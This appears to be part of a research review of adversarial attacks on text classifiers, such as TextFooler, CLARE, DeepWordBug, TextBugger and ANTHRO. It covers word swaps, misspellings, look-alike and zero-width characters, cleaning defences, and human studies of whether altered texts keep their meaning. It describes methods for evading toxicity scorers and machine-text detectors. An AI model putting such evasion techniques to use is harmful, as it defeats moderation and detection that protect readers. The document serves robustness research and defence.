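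Masked language models make fewer such mistakes because they use the surrounding words. But a word they propose can fit the context and still change the meaning. Garg and Ramakrishnan point out that "bad" fits "The food was good" as well as "good" does, and they rely on the similarity filter to remove it. Li, Ma and colleagues concede that BERT's candidates are sometimes antonyms or irrelevant words, but they filter out antonyms only when the victim is a sentiment classifier. On a news classifier, nothing in that step would stop "rose" from replacing "fell". One of their published examples of a successful attack changes "Some rooms have balconies" to "Many rooms have balconies", which would be a different claim in a news report.

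Li, Zhang and colleagues ran CLARE and TextFooler on the same AG News item, about a plan to deliver live television to customers of the phone company Sprint. In TextFooler's version, the network was built "to doing viva television". CLARE's version is readable, but the customers now get "cable television". CLARE also replaced "the chipmaker" with "Qualcomm", which is harmless because the two are the same company. A reader would suspect TextFooler's sentence at once but probably believe CLARE's, so the more fluent edit is worse for someone who needs the facts intact.

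Programs that replace words one at a time have trouble with fixed phrases. Zhu and colleagues print an altered AG News item about an email scam at Wiltshire Police, in which "fraud squad chief" has become "hoax battalion leiter". Each replacement is related to the original word: a hoax is a kind of fraud, a battalion is a group under command, and *Leiter* is German for a head or manager. But the new phrase no longer names a police job. The classifier labeled the original item Science and Technology with 97% confidence and the altered one World with 54%. When Zhu and colleagues' detector hid the suspicious words, confidence in the original class returned to 96%.

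Small shifts also add up over several swaps. Suppose each swap independently has a 95% chance of preserving the meaning, an invented figure. After nine swaps, about TextFooler's average on AG News, the chance that all of them preserve it is 0.95⁹, or 63%. After 100 swaps, as in one of the longer articles, it is below 1%. In the paper by Zhu and colleagues, another altered item, about an Olympic cyclist, contains eleven replacements. The "road cycling individual time trial" became "routing bicycles capita time experiments", and "Wednesday" became "Domingos", Portuguese for "Sundays".

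The similarity filter may not catch this gradual drift. Jin and colleagues say the filter compares each new version with the original text, but their pseudocode compares it with the previous version. A program that follows the pseudocode can make many small changes, each within the limit, and end up with a text far from the original. In their classification tests, the share of changed words explained 94% of the variation in similarity scores.

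### The search favours swaps that change the meaning

These mistakes are probably more common among the finished examples than among the candidates, because the search keeps candidates that shift the victim classifier's output. A classifier that works reasonably well responds to meaning, so a candidate that changes the meaning is more likely to change the classifier's answer. For example, replacing "good" with "bad" in a review should change the answer.

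Suppose an attack tries 1,000 candidates. These numbers are invented. One hundred of them, or 10%, change the meaning, and 60% of those flip the victim's answer, which gives 60 flips. Of the 900 faithful candidates, only 5% flip it, which gives 45. The attack therefore has 105 successes, and 60 of them, or 57%, changed the meaning. In general, if a share p of the candidates changes the meaning, and these flip the victim at rate a while the others flip it at rate b, then

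share of successes that changed the meaning = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

The next table varies the example.

| Invented case | Candidates that change the meaning | Flips from those | Flips from faithful candidates | Successes that changed the meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 100 of 1,000 | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| A filter first removes 80 of the bad candidates | 20 of 920 | 12 | 45 | 21% |
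| Faithful synonyms flip the victim only 1% of the time | 100 of 1,000 | 60 | 9 | 87% |

In the second case, the filter leaves only about 2% bad candidates and removes no faithful ones, yet about a fifth of the successes still changed the meaning. The third case is more awkward for anyone testing a model, because as the victim gets better at ignoring harmless synonyms, a larger share of the remaining "successes" are texts whose meaning changed.

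How the meaning shifts depends on which parts of it the victim model uses. A topic classifier's output probably depends little on whether something happened on Wednesday or Thursday, so the search isn't especially likely to choose a wrong date. It is more likely to choose a wrong industry, product or job title. On AG News, 64% of CLARE's replacements were of nouns, which Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute to the weight that topic classifiers give to characteristic nouns. For one item, about the resignation of the US government's "cybersecurity chief", CLARE's candidate replacements for this phrase included "consultant", "scientist" and "secretary", any of which would misreport who resigned.

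Experiments that remove a filter fit this account. When Li, Zhang and colleagues dropped the requirement that a new word be likely in its context, CLARE's success rate on AG News rose from 79.1% to 95.7%, while average similarity to the original fell from 0.76 to 0.61. Dropping the similarity requirement instead raised success to 82.4% and lowered similarity to 0.70. Jin and colleagues saw the same pattern when they removed TextFooler's similarity filter. This does not prove the account, because removing a filter also gives the search more candidates, which would produce more successes even if changes in meaning made no difference. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to label a sample of all candidates, including the failed ones, as meaning-changing or meaning-preserving, and compare how often each group changes the victim model's prediction.

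### One changed word can be enough

An obvious response to shifts in meaning is to allow fewer edits. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish et al., 2024) found that existing attacks often need only one. On AG News, 17.0% of TextFooler's successful attacks and 38.6% of CLARE's changed a single word. On film reviews, the shares were 49.2% and 66.2%. The attacks also often used the same words. For example, the classifier repeatedly labeled business news as technology after "online" was inserted.

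The researchers then measured how many words have this power. They took a BERT classifier with a vocabulary of about 30,000 words and tried each word in place of every word in the AG News texts. They call the share of texts whose classification a word can flip its "flip capability". This was at least 6.5% for 95% of the vocabulary, and at least 38.7% for the most powerful 0.1% of words. The average was about 9%, so roughly 2,700 words in the vocabulary could each flip an average news item if put in the right place.

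These figures don't measure whether the new sentence makes sense or resembles the old one, and very few of the 2,700 words can be synonyms of anything in the item. The count is therefore a poor guide to how many faithful attacks exist, but it does show how many unfaithful ones a search can find if its filters are loose.

Xu and colleagues used this measurement to build an attack. Their program tries the 50 most powerful words at every position, collects up to 50 edits that work, and outputs the one with the best combined score for similarity and fluency. By changing one word per item, it succeeded on 82.7% of AG News items, close to CLARE's 84.4%. People gave 87% of the altered items their original label, slightly more than for TextFooler or CLARE, but rated their similarity to the originals at only 3.47 out of 5.

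An attack that changes only one word can still change the meaning. In the invented sentence "The retailer will close 40 shops," adding "online" before "retailer" keeps every original word and leaves the grammar intact. In a long article, it would change well under 1% of the text. But it tells readers that a different kind of company is closing its shops.

The classifier may not be making a mistake when it moves such an item to technology. When Li, Zhang and colleagues had people label unaltered AG News items, only 71% of the answers matched the official label, which they attribute to overlap between classes such as business and technology. A report about an online retailer could reasonably go in either.

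### Attempts at repair

Word-by-word substitution can turn "New York" into "Fresh York" and "high school" into "tall school". Yang and colleagues tried to protect such fixed phrases by replacing two words at a time. Their program first looks up each pair of neighbouring words in WordNet. If the pair has synonyms, the program uses them as candidates, such as "secondary school" for "high school". Otherwise it replaces single words. It also tries different combinations of swaps instead of working down a fixed list, so that it can stop after fewer changes.

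This removes the silliest results, but the replacements can still be wrong. The researchers offer "Data Mining" as a better substitute for "Machine Learning" than "Device Learning". It reads better, but data mining is a different field. Their main example is a report on executive pay that begins with "NEW YORK". The program replaced this with "Empire State", which was enough to change the report's classification from business to technology. "Empire State" is a nickname for the state, but "NEW YORK" at the start of a news report means the city. The new text still scored 0.9877 for similarity. A three-word phrase, such as "fraud squad chief", is also too long for the method to treat as a unit.

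Other parts of the method make wrong facts more likely. Besides synonyms, it accepts words that share a "sememe", a basic unit of meaning, in a Chinese-English database called HowNet. One sememe of "apple" is "fruit", so the name of another fruit could qualify. If a word names a person, place or organisation, the program also adds a candidate name of the same type that appears frequently in news of the other classes. Substituting that name is a sensible way to mislead a topic classifier, but it changes who did something or where it happened.

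Zhao and colleagues tried to reduce the number of edits. Their method, TAMPERS, first swaps words greedily until the victim model's prediction changes. It then restores the least important of the swapped words and runs a genetic search for new replacements at the remaining positions. If the search finds a set that still changes the prediction, TAMPERS restores another word, and repeats the process until it can go no further. On long film reviews, TAMPERS changed 2.3% of words, compared with 8.7% for TextFooler and 5.1% for PWWS.

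Fewer edits did not always keep the text closer to the original, even by the researchers' own similarity score. On restaurant and business reviews, TAMPERS changed 4.3% of the words and BERT-Attack changed 6.8%, but BERT-Attack scored slightly higher, at 89.7 to 89.1. In the review of "a good film", TAMPERS needed only one swap, but it turned real praise into faint praise by calling the film "harmless". The selection effect might make such shifts common. Swaps that contribute little to the wrong answer are the easiest to undo, and many of those will be synonyms that preserve the meaning. If only one swap remains, it has to change the victim model's answer by itself.

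Stricter filters are the other option, but the strict constraints used by Morris and colleagues eliminated most successful attacks. A less restrictive rule for news would forbid changes to names, numbers and dates, much as TextFooler already leaves function words alone. That would have preserved "Wednesday" and "New York" but still allowed "live television" to become "cable television".

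## What do character-level edits preserve, and what noise do they add?

An attack can also misspell a word instead of replacing it. This adds an error that anyone can see, but a reader who sees "live telveision" still knows what the writer meant. The classifier may no longer recognise the word.

### Why a misspelling fools a classifier

*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) attributes the effect to the classifier's limited dictionary. Many models of that period used a fixed list of words, often no more than 50,000, and gave every other string the same "unknown" embedding. Misspelling "television" therefore has much the same effect on such a model as deleting it. People can recover the word with little effort. In a psychological study the paper cites, swapped letters slowed reading by about 11%.

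Newer models, including BERT, break an unfamiliar word into shorter pieces. "Telveision" might become "tel", "ve" and "ision", a sequence the model has rarely or never seen. Substituting letters from another alphabet has a similar effect, turning common pieces into rare or unknown ones (Creanga and Dinu, 2026, *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*).

Large language models handle typos better. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) added typos to up to 16 word pieces per question and found that larger models lost some accuracy, but less than smaller ones. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) describes GPT-4, now an old model, as approaching human resilience to misspellings. A platform that screens millions of posts may still use a smaller, cheaper model.

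### The edits and the methods

The examples below alter words from the item about Nordal Chemicals.

| Edit | Example | What a reader probably sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swap two letters | "injrued" | A typing error |
| Delete a letter | "injued" | A typing error |
| Insert a letter | "injuured" | A typing error |
| Replace a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard | "inkured" | A typing error |
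| Replace a letter with a similar digit | "t0xic" | A disguise |
| Add a space or punctuation | "tox ic", "tox-ic" | A formatting fault |
| Replace a letter with its double from another alphabet | "toxic" with a Cyrillic "о" | Usually nothing |
| Insert an invisible character | "toxic" with a zero-width space inside | Nothing |

DeepWordBug, an attack by Gao and colleagues, needs only the target classifier's output scores. It finds the words that matter most to the prediction by replacing each word in turn with "unknown", or by a related test. It then misspells those words until it reaches a fixed number of edits. With 30 edits allowed, one classifier's accuracy on AG News fell from 90.5% to 24.8%. But the average item has 41 words and each edit goes to a different word, so the attack could misspell almost three-quarters of an item's words.

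At that density, the edits also damage the meaning. In an altered business email, "would you have" became "woulg yuo hvae", "Texas" became "texma" and "Carthage" became "caethage". Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, warns that excessive misspelling may change a text's meaning irreversibly. Some texts are misclassified after far fewer edits. DeepWordBug changed the predicted label of a report on a Saudi trial from World to Science and Technology by blanking out one letter in "could" and one in "reform".

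*HotFlip* (2017) introduces a white-box attack that uses the model's gradients to estimate which single character replacement would increase the error most, then searches for replacements that work well together. The attack treats an insertion or deletion as a series of replacements. According to *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019), one or two replacements under strict constraints produce only a few successful examples.

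*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) combines misspellings with word substitution. Without access to the model, the attack first finds the most influential sentences, then the most influential words in them. For each word it tries five edits: adding a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, substituting a similar or neighbouring character, and replacing the whole word. It keeps whichever edit lowers the model's score most. Against Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer, it succeeded on 60.1% of toxic comments and changed 5.6% of the words.

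### Why a typo stands out more in the news

Li, Ji and colleagues tested their edits on crowd workers, using film reviews and Wikipedia comments. The workers gave 94.9% of the altered texts their original label, compared with 95.5% of the unaltered ones. This is good evidence that the edits preserved the sentiment or abusiveness of the texts, but the workers did not check any facts.

They also marked suspicious words, and found 30.1% of the edits. Added spaces were the easiest to find and whole-word replacements the hardest, so the misspellings alone were probably easier to find than the average suggests. Readers are more likely to notice at least one edit when there are several. In some of the tests, a toxic comment needed about six changed words. If a reader has an independent 30% chance of noticing each one, the chance of missing all six is 0.7⁶, or about 12%.

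The edits were also somewhat harder to notice because the texts already contained errors. The original writers had made 34.5% of all the errors, and the workers found 38.0% of those, a slightly higher share than of the added ones. A news article has usually gone through an editor and a spelling checker, so it has far fewer errors that could obscure an attack.

Readers also interpret typos in news articles differently from typos in social media posts. In a post, "A fire injrued 14 workers" suggests hurried typing, but on a newspaper's site it suggests that nobody checked the copy, and a reader may then wonder whether anyone checked the number 14. Several such errors could make the whole page look like a forgery. The edits preserve the facts in the sentence but reduce the publisher's credibility, which gives readers less reason to believe those facts.

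Look-alike letters mostly avoid this problem, since the page looks unchanged. *Occluded Oculus* (2026) notes that the swaps are visible in some fonts and that some software displays the underlying character codes. They can also break ordinary functions. A plain text search for the company Nordal may miss the article if the "o" in its name is Cyrillic.

### ANTHRO: misspellings that people wrote

Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, tried to make the noise look human by using altered spellings that people had written. Their method, ANTHRO, extracted more than 600,000 of these spellings from about 18 million texts, mostly online comments and posts. It groups words by sound, using an extended version of Soundex, an old system for indexing surnames that gives "Smith" and "Smyth" the same code. To attack a word, ANTHRO looks up spellings that share its sound code and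 first two letters and are at most one edit away, such as "republikan" for "Republican". It then keeps the spelling that lowers the victim model's score most.

People use many of these spellings. Le and colleagues used ANTHRO and TextBugger to generate misspellings of over 3,000 offensive words, then searched for them in 34 million online news comments. They found 55.7% of ANTHRO's misspellings and 7.1% of TextBugger's. The comparison favours ANTHRO because it had already drawn on similar comments.

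In the human evaluation, people saw a toxic comment with two altered versions, one from each attack. They chose the version that better preserved the meaning and, in a separate task, the one more likely to have been written by a human. A score of 0.5 means no preference.

| Judges | ANTHRO preferred for meaning | ANTHRO preferred as human-written |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crowd workers | 0.82 | 0.71 |
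| Professional annotators | 0.75 | 0.70 |

Each score is based on only about 50 judgements, but all four differences are statistically significant. These differences show that ANTHRO's versions were better than TextBugger's, but not whether readers would accept them without a comparison.

The larger difficulty for news is that some judges said they decided what seemed "human" from what they had seen in Reddit and YouTube comments. A spelling that is typical of such comments can still look wrong in an article. Some of the collected spellings also express an opinion. "DemocRATs" names the same party as "Democrats", but using it would make a news report partisan.

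### When one character changes a fact

Thorne and Vlachos think a single-character edit is unlikely to change a sentence's meaning by accident. Gao and colleagues similarly argue that a misspelling should rarely produce another real word, because there are about 8 billion possible seven-letter strings and at most 50,000 words in a typical dictionary.

That calculation treats the misspelling as a random string, but it always closely resembles a real word, and a small change can often turn one real word into another. Le and colleagues report that TextBugger turned the seven-letter word "garbage" into "garage", and "dumb" into "dub". The risk is higher for short words. Replacing one letter of "not" gives 75 possible strings, and at least 16 of them are English words, including "now". That change would turn the company's statement that the smoke was not toxic into a statement that it was now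 toxic.

Digits are the extreme case. A reader can repair "injrued" because it isn't a word, but every replacement of a digit in "14" by another gives a string that is just as plausible to look at. These invented edits each change, move or delete a single character:

| What changes | Original | Edited | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digit | "14 workers" | "74 workers" | 60 more people injured |
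| Decimal point | "1.4 million" | "14 million" | Ten times as many |
| Unit | "5 mg" | "5 kg" | A million times as much |
| Magnitude | "3 million" | "3 billion" | A thousand times as many |
| Name | "Iran" | "Iraq" | Another country |
| Verb | "sued the supplier" | "used the supplier" | No lawsuit |
| Short word | "not toxic" | "now toxic" | The opposite claim |

TextBugger partly guards against edits that accidentally produce real words. It swaps letters only in words longer than four letters and adds spaces only to words shorter than six, because a longer word might split into two real ones. The first rule would prevent a swap from turning "sued" into "used", but "martial law" could still become "marital law". An attack on news would have to extend the ban on changing names, numbers and dates to units and short words, and reject any edit that produces a dictionary word.

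How often a search picks a digit depends on the victim model. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) tested nine detectors of machine-written text. Attacking the numbers in a text reduced the share of machine-written texts caught by Binoculars, one of the strongest detectors, only from 74% to 71%. A search against Binoculars would therefore gain little by changing numbers. A fact-checker has to compare numbers with evidence, so a search against one would gain much more by changing them.

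### How far cleaning undoes the edits

A defender can try to repair a text before classifying it. Gao and colleagues put a simple spelling corrector in front of an AG News classifier that was 88.45% accurate on clean text. DeepWordBug cut accuracy to 12.28% by inserting letters, and the corrector raised it to 82.07%. With correction, accuracy recovered to only 62.43% when the attack deleted one letter per word, and to 33.67% when it deleted two.

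Misspellings that people invented are harder to correct. Le and colleagues cleaned accents and look-alike characters and then applied NeuSpell, a neural spelling corrector. ANTHRO, which uses such misspellings, still succeeded on 73.7% of texts on average, compared with 66.3% for TextBugger. Both attacks try many spellings of each word, so they need only one that the corrector misses.

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested a spelling corrector with four language models and two sets of questions. The corrector restored 67.0% of the damaged words, but accuracy did not recover significantly in any of the eight combinations, and in one it got significantly worse. The step that flags suspicious words had a false-repair rate of 22–25%. News is full of names that such a program could mistake for errors. This corrector chooses the most frequent known word within two edits, so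 it could change "Nordal" to "normal". It would probably also leave "now toxic" unchanged, because both words are spelled correctly.

Cleaning works much better on look-alike and invisible characters. A common tool, the standard Unicode procedure NFKC, replaces variant forms of a character with the plain form but doesn't convert letters between alphabets. When Creanga and Dinu replaced 20% of characters with look-alikes, 41% of machine-written texts got past a detector. NFKC left that figure unchanged, while a table that maps each look-alike to its Latin counterpart cut it to 2%.

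Shill and Nandi had similar results. Removing zero-width characters returned all nine detectors to their normal performance and restored 97% of the documents exactly. One detector had wrongly flagged 98.5% of human-written documents that contained these characters, and after cleaning it flagged 1.0%. For look-alike characters, a table of 47 pairs brought detection back to 86–104% of its normal level. Unicode's list of 1,861 mappings did worse and caused four of the nine detectors to wrongly flag more human-written documents. Cleaning did not help with misspellings, though these had hardly affected the detectors.

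Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Global Scalars*, found a smaller recovery. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random machine-written text higher than a random human one, so guessing gives 50%. Under character-level attacks, the existing detector DetectAnyLLM scored 52.7%. Applying NFKC and removing zero-width characters raised this to 61.4%. The researchers' own detector, NeuroStat, rose from 71.2% or 72.4%, depending on the version, to 74.9%.

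The missing look-alike table may explain part of the gap, since NFKC would have left any Cyrillic letters in place. The study's attack also used language models to rewrite the texts, which character cleaning cannot undo.

*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) reports that cleaning text is an effective defence when a detector is in use, but that cleaning the training texts removes the altered examples the detector could have learned from.

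Cleaning can itself change facts. NFKC turns the superscript in "10⁶" into an ordinary digit, so a million becomes 106. The *DeBERTa-ConPara* procedure also strips accents, which would turn the French "tué" (killed) into "tue" (kills). This does little harm in a temporary copy for the classifier, but a publisher that stored the cleaned version would add errors to its own articles.

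## Do people agree that the altered texts mean the same?

A spelling corrector can undo many misspellings, but it isn't designed to reverse an attack that replaces one real word with another. Whether such a swap matters depends on how readers understand it. Researchers have asked people since the first word-substitution attacks whether the altered texts mean the same as the originals. Some studies find that they nearly always do and others that they almost never do, probably in part because the studies word the question differently.

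### TextFooler's own check

Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler with human judges in 2019, using 100 sentences from each of two datasets. MR contains sentences from film reviews, and the task is to classify each as positive or negative. SNLI contains pairs of short sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Two native English speakers completed each task.

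The judges labelled a shuffled mix of original and altered sentences. Their labels for the two versions agreed in 92% of cases on MR and 85% on SNLI. They also rated each altered sentence as similar to its original (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The average score was 0.91 on MR and 0.86 on SNLI. Grammar ratings on MR fell slightly, from 4.22 to 4.01 out of 5.

The 92% figure has a margin of error of about five points because the sample was only 100 sentences. But later studies also found that TextFooler's edits keep a review's label at similar rates, though they found much less support for the high similarity scores.

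### "Similar" or "the same meaning"?

In 2020, Morris and colleagues asked workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to rate texts altered by TextFooler and the genetic attack. The texts came from MR and two sets of longer reviews, IMDB (films) and Yelp (mostly businesses). For each text, ten workers saw the original and altered versions side by side, with the changed characters highlighted, and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning.

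TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both well below the 4 that Morris and colleagues require. In one edit, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

On MR alone, TextFooler averaged 3.37, or 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. Jin and colleagues reported 0.91 for the same attack and dataset. The wording may not explain the whole gap. The two studies used different judges, and Jin and colleagues took their MR sentences from an attack on an older kind of neural network, while Morris and colleagues attacked BERT.

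Still, the wording of the question probably matters, as Morris and colleagues warn. The invented sentences "The minister denied the report" and "The minister confirmed the report" share four of their five words, so someone could reasonably call them similar, but nobody would say they mean the same. Mechanical Turk offers a ready-made form that asks about similarity, with answers from "Not Similar At All" to "Highly Similar".

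Even a better question can produce wrong answers. In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) asked workers whether replacing one word with another preserves the meaning of a sentence. In a trial run, many agreed that swapping "good" and "bad" does. The researchers then added an example and a note that the question was not whether both words fit the same context.

Similarity ratings are also weak evidence that a text has kept its label. In *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021), people rated TextFooler's reviews as the closest to the originals among the three attacks tested, but the paper's own attack preserved the sentiment better. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) describes a sensible design in which judges answer separate questions about similarity, fluency and sentiment. They see the original only for the similarity question, so they have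 to judge sentiment from the altered text alone.

### Can readers tell that a text has been altered?

Morris and colleagues also showed people a shuffled mix of original and altered MR sentences and asked whether each was real or computer-altered. The judges were right 69.2% of the time overall, where guessing would give 50%. They correctly identified 57% of the altered sentences and mistook 18.6% of the originals for altered ones.

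43% of the judgements on altered sentences were "real", which is a mixed result for an attacker. These sentences were about 20 words long, and longer texts would probably do worse.

### TFAdjusted: tightening the filters until people agree

Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of TextFooler, called TFAdjusted. They kept the search and changed the filters in three ways.

1. **Word similarity.** They asked people whether replacing one word with another generally preserves the meaning of a sentence, and compared the answers with the similarity of the two embeddings. On this basis they set the minimum at 0.9. Jin and colleagues' paper gives 0.7 for TextFooler, but Morris and colleagues and Hauser and colleagues both report 0.5.
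2. **Sentence similarity.** With the word minimum at 0.9, they ran the attack at five sentence minimums from 0.95 to 0.99, and ten people rated each of 100 examples per setting. At 0.98, people on average agreed that the meaning was the same. The scores came from a version of BERT trained to compare sentences.
3. **Grammar.** A free grammar checker, LanguageTool, rejected any edit that added an error.

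The table shows the effect of all three changes together. MultiNLI is a dataset like SNLI but with more varied texts. Nobody rated the meaning of the altered texts from either dataset.

| Dataset | Meaning, TextFooler (1–5) | Meaning, TFAdjusted (1–5) | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
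| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The ratings rose to about 4, although Yelp's was slightly lower, and most of the previously successful attacks failed. People's accuracy at spotting the altered MR sentences also fell, from 69.2% to 58.8%.

The grammar result is less certain. LanguageTool found no errors introduced by TFAdjusted, but it may miss errors that people notice. In a later study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, people reported new errors in 40.6% of altered texts, while LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7%.

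Morris and colleagues print ten randomly chosen attacks on MR. TextFooler succeeded on nine and TFAdjusted on one. Some of the attacks that succeeded only with TextFooler were plainly invalid, such as changing "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" and "why either is impossible" to "why either is conceivable". TFAdjusted's one success changed a film's "clever bits" to "clever traits", where TextFooler had written "clever smithereens".

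In a clearer example of a valid attack, TFAdjusted changed "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", and the classifier's answer went from negative to positive. No reader would take the new sentence as a recommendation to see the film, so the classifier made a real error.

#### Which filter mattered most

To find out, the researchers removed one filter at a time and measured the success rate again.

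| Filters in use | IMDB | Yelp | MR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Without the grammar checker | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |
| Without the sentence minimum | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| Without the word minimum | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |

The minimum similarity required for each swapped word accounted for most of the filtering. Without it, the attack succeeded on 87.1% of IMDB reviews, even though every altered review still had to score at least 0.98 for similarity. This is probably partly because a single swap hardly changes the score of a review of about 200 words. On MR's much shorter sentences, the same filters stopped almost half the attacks. A full news article is often longer than a review, so a filter that scores the whole text would probably miss even more.

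TextFooler's reported lead over the genetic attack came from looser constraints, not a better search, although the genetic search needed over 40 times as many queries. People still rated TextFooler's texts higher for preserving meaning than the genetic attack's. Morris and colleagues suspect this was because TextFooler also checks sentence similarity.

### Rating the swaps one at a time

Hauser and colleagues asked workers about single swaps instead of whole texts. They ran four attacks on AG News items and short Yelp reviews, then took 100 swaps from each attack. Workers saw each swap in a short text fragment, with the changed word highlighted, and rated from 1 to 7 whether the change preserved the meaning. For another 100 swaps per attack, workers saw only the two words.

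| Attack | Average, words alone | Average, in context | Rated above 5 in context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

Even TextFooler's swaps mostly fell short of a rating of 5, which means only "somewhat agree". PWWS did nearly as well as TextFooler when people saw only the words, but much worse when they saw them in context. This is consistent with its tendency to pick a dictionary synonym for the wrong sense of a word. BAE had the strictest sentence filter of the four and the worst ratings.

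The researchers then estimated how many complete texts preserve the meaning. They call an altered text valid only if every swap in it is valid. If p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words, and q is the share of swaps that people accept, then

share of valid texts ≈ p(1)·q + p(2)·q² + p(3)·q³ + …

For TextFooler, q is 0.24, so a text with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid, one with two swaps about 6%, and one with three about 1.4%. Adding these up over the number of words each attack changed gives about 4% for TextFooler and about 1% for BAE. These results are the basis for the paper's claim that 96–99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning.

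The claim comes from a calculation, because nobody rated the complete texts. The calculation treats the swaps as independent, and a single swap with an average rating of 4.9 is enough to disqualify a long review. Hauser and colleagues think their estimate is still generous, partly because readers probably become less forgiving as changes add up. They may be right, but a review with ten good swaps and one poorly chosen adjective often keeps its message.

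The strict rule is easier to defend for news. One wrong company name makes an item false, however good the other swaps are.

### Nine attacks and 378 readers

Dyrmishi and colleagues published a much larger survey in 2023. They recruited 378 adults and tested nine word-level attacks on IMDB, MR and Yelp reviews of at most 50 words. Each participant judged five altered and five original texts, never both versions of the same text. Participants then looked for the changed words in four more altered texts and compared those four with their originals.

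People gave the correct label to 88.78% of the unaltered reviews and 71.86% of the altered texts, so the attacks account for a difference of about 17 percentage points. The paper says the attacks changed how people understood the other 28.14% of the altered texts, but people also mislabeled 11.22% of the unaltered reviews. Some reviews are ambiguous, and some labels in the datasets may be wrong.

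The attacks differ widely around that average. In the table, FGA is a faster version of the genetic attack. IGA and PSO also use evolutionary searches, while the Kuleshov attack uses a greedy one. The last column is the average answer to whether the altered text preserves the original meaning, on a scale from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes").

| Attack | Correct label | Points below originals | Suspected of being altered | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
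| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BAE | 55.4% | 33.4 | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 33.4 | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 25.3 | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 17.7 | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 14.0 | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 4.6 | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.9 | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 2.0 | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 1.3 | 59.1% | 2.58 |

On texts from BAE and CLARE, readers did little better than the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. Both attacks use a language model to fill in a hidden word, so they can replace "good" with "bad". For FGA, TextFooler, Kuleshov and IGA, the difference from the originals was not statistically significant.

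Readers could evidently tell whether a reviewer liked something while doubting that the altered text meant the same as the original. They labelled TextFooler's texts correctly almost as often as the originals, but gave them only 2.47 for meaning, about halfway between "somehow" and "almost". They labelled Kuleshov's texts correctly more often than TextFooler's, but scored them lower for meaning.

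#### Suspicion

People suspected 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals. In the texts they suspected, they picked out 45.28% of the changed words. In the separate task, where they knew how many words to look for, they found 52.38%. People suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they rated least clear, but only 25.5% of those they rated clearest.

Rare words may be part of the problem. Hauser and colleagues found that the median word TextFooler removed appeared 736 times in the AG News training data, while the median word it added appeared 18 times.

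Two features of the survey probably raised these numbers. The researchers told people at the start that a program might have replaced some words, and few readers of real reviews would be looking for that. They also aimed for an even spread of light and heavy edits, up to 40% of the words, instead of sampling the attacks' ordinary output. Heavier edits made people more suspicious and lowered the meaning ratings, but had no measurable effect on the labels.

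### Are there any faithful examples?

Automatic attacks received poor ratings, but a careful person might do better. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, asked 43 people to attack a sentiment classifier by hand. They could replace single words in a film review but not add or delete any. The screen showed which words mattered most to the classifier and how its output changed after each replacement.

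People fooled the classifier on 86% of reviews when they could make any replacements they liked, and on 48.8% of 170 reviews when they had to preserve the meaning and grammar. Their successful examples that kept the sentiment took an average of 10.9 queries, compared with 515 for TextFooler.

Mozes and colleagues conclude that people can produce a substantial number of meaning-preserving examples, but the ratings from their second group of judges support a more modest claim. These judges found that only 58% of the successful hand-made examples kept the original sentiment, compared with 93% for TextFooler and 82% for BAE. So at most about 48 of the 170 reviews (28%) led to a successful example that kept the original sentiment. Among the examples that kept the sentiment, the hand-made ones did not read significantly more naturally than the machine-made ones.

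Even these figures measure sentiment, not meaning. One reviewer called a film "one of the dullest movies" they had ever seen. A person changed "dullest" to "simplest", while TextFooler changed it to "neatest". TextFooler's sentence praises the film, but judges who read the whole altered review still rated it as very negative, evidently because of the rest of the text.

There is better evidence that some valid examples exist. People on average agreed that TFAdjusted's edits preserved the meaning. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a collection of adversarial examples for testing language models, used five people to label each candidate that reached the human check, and kept it only if at least four chose the original label. Filtering removed an average of 86% of the examples based on film reviews, but a test set does not need a high success rate.

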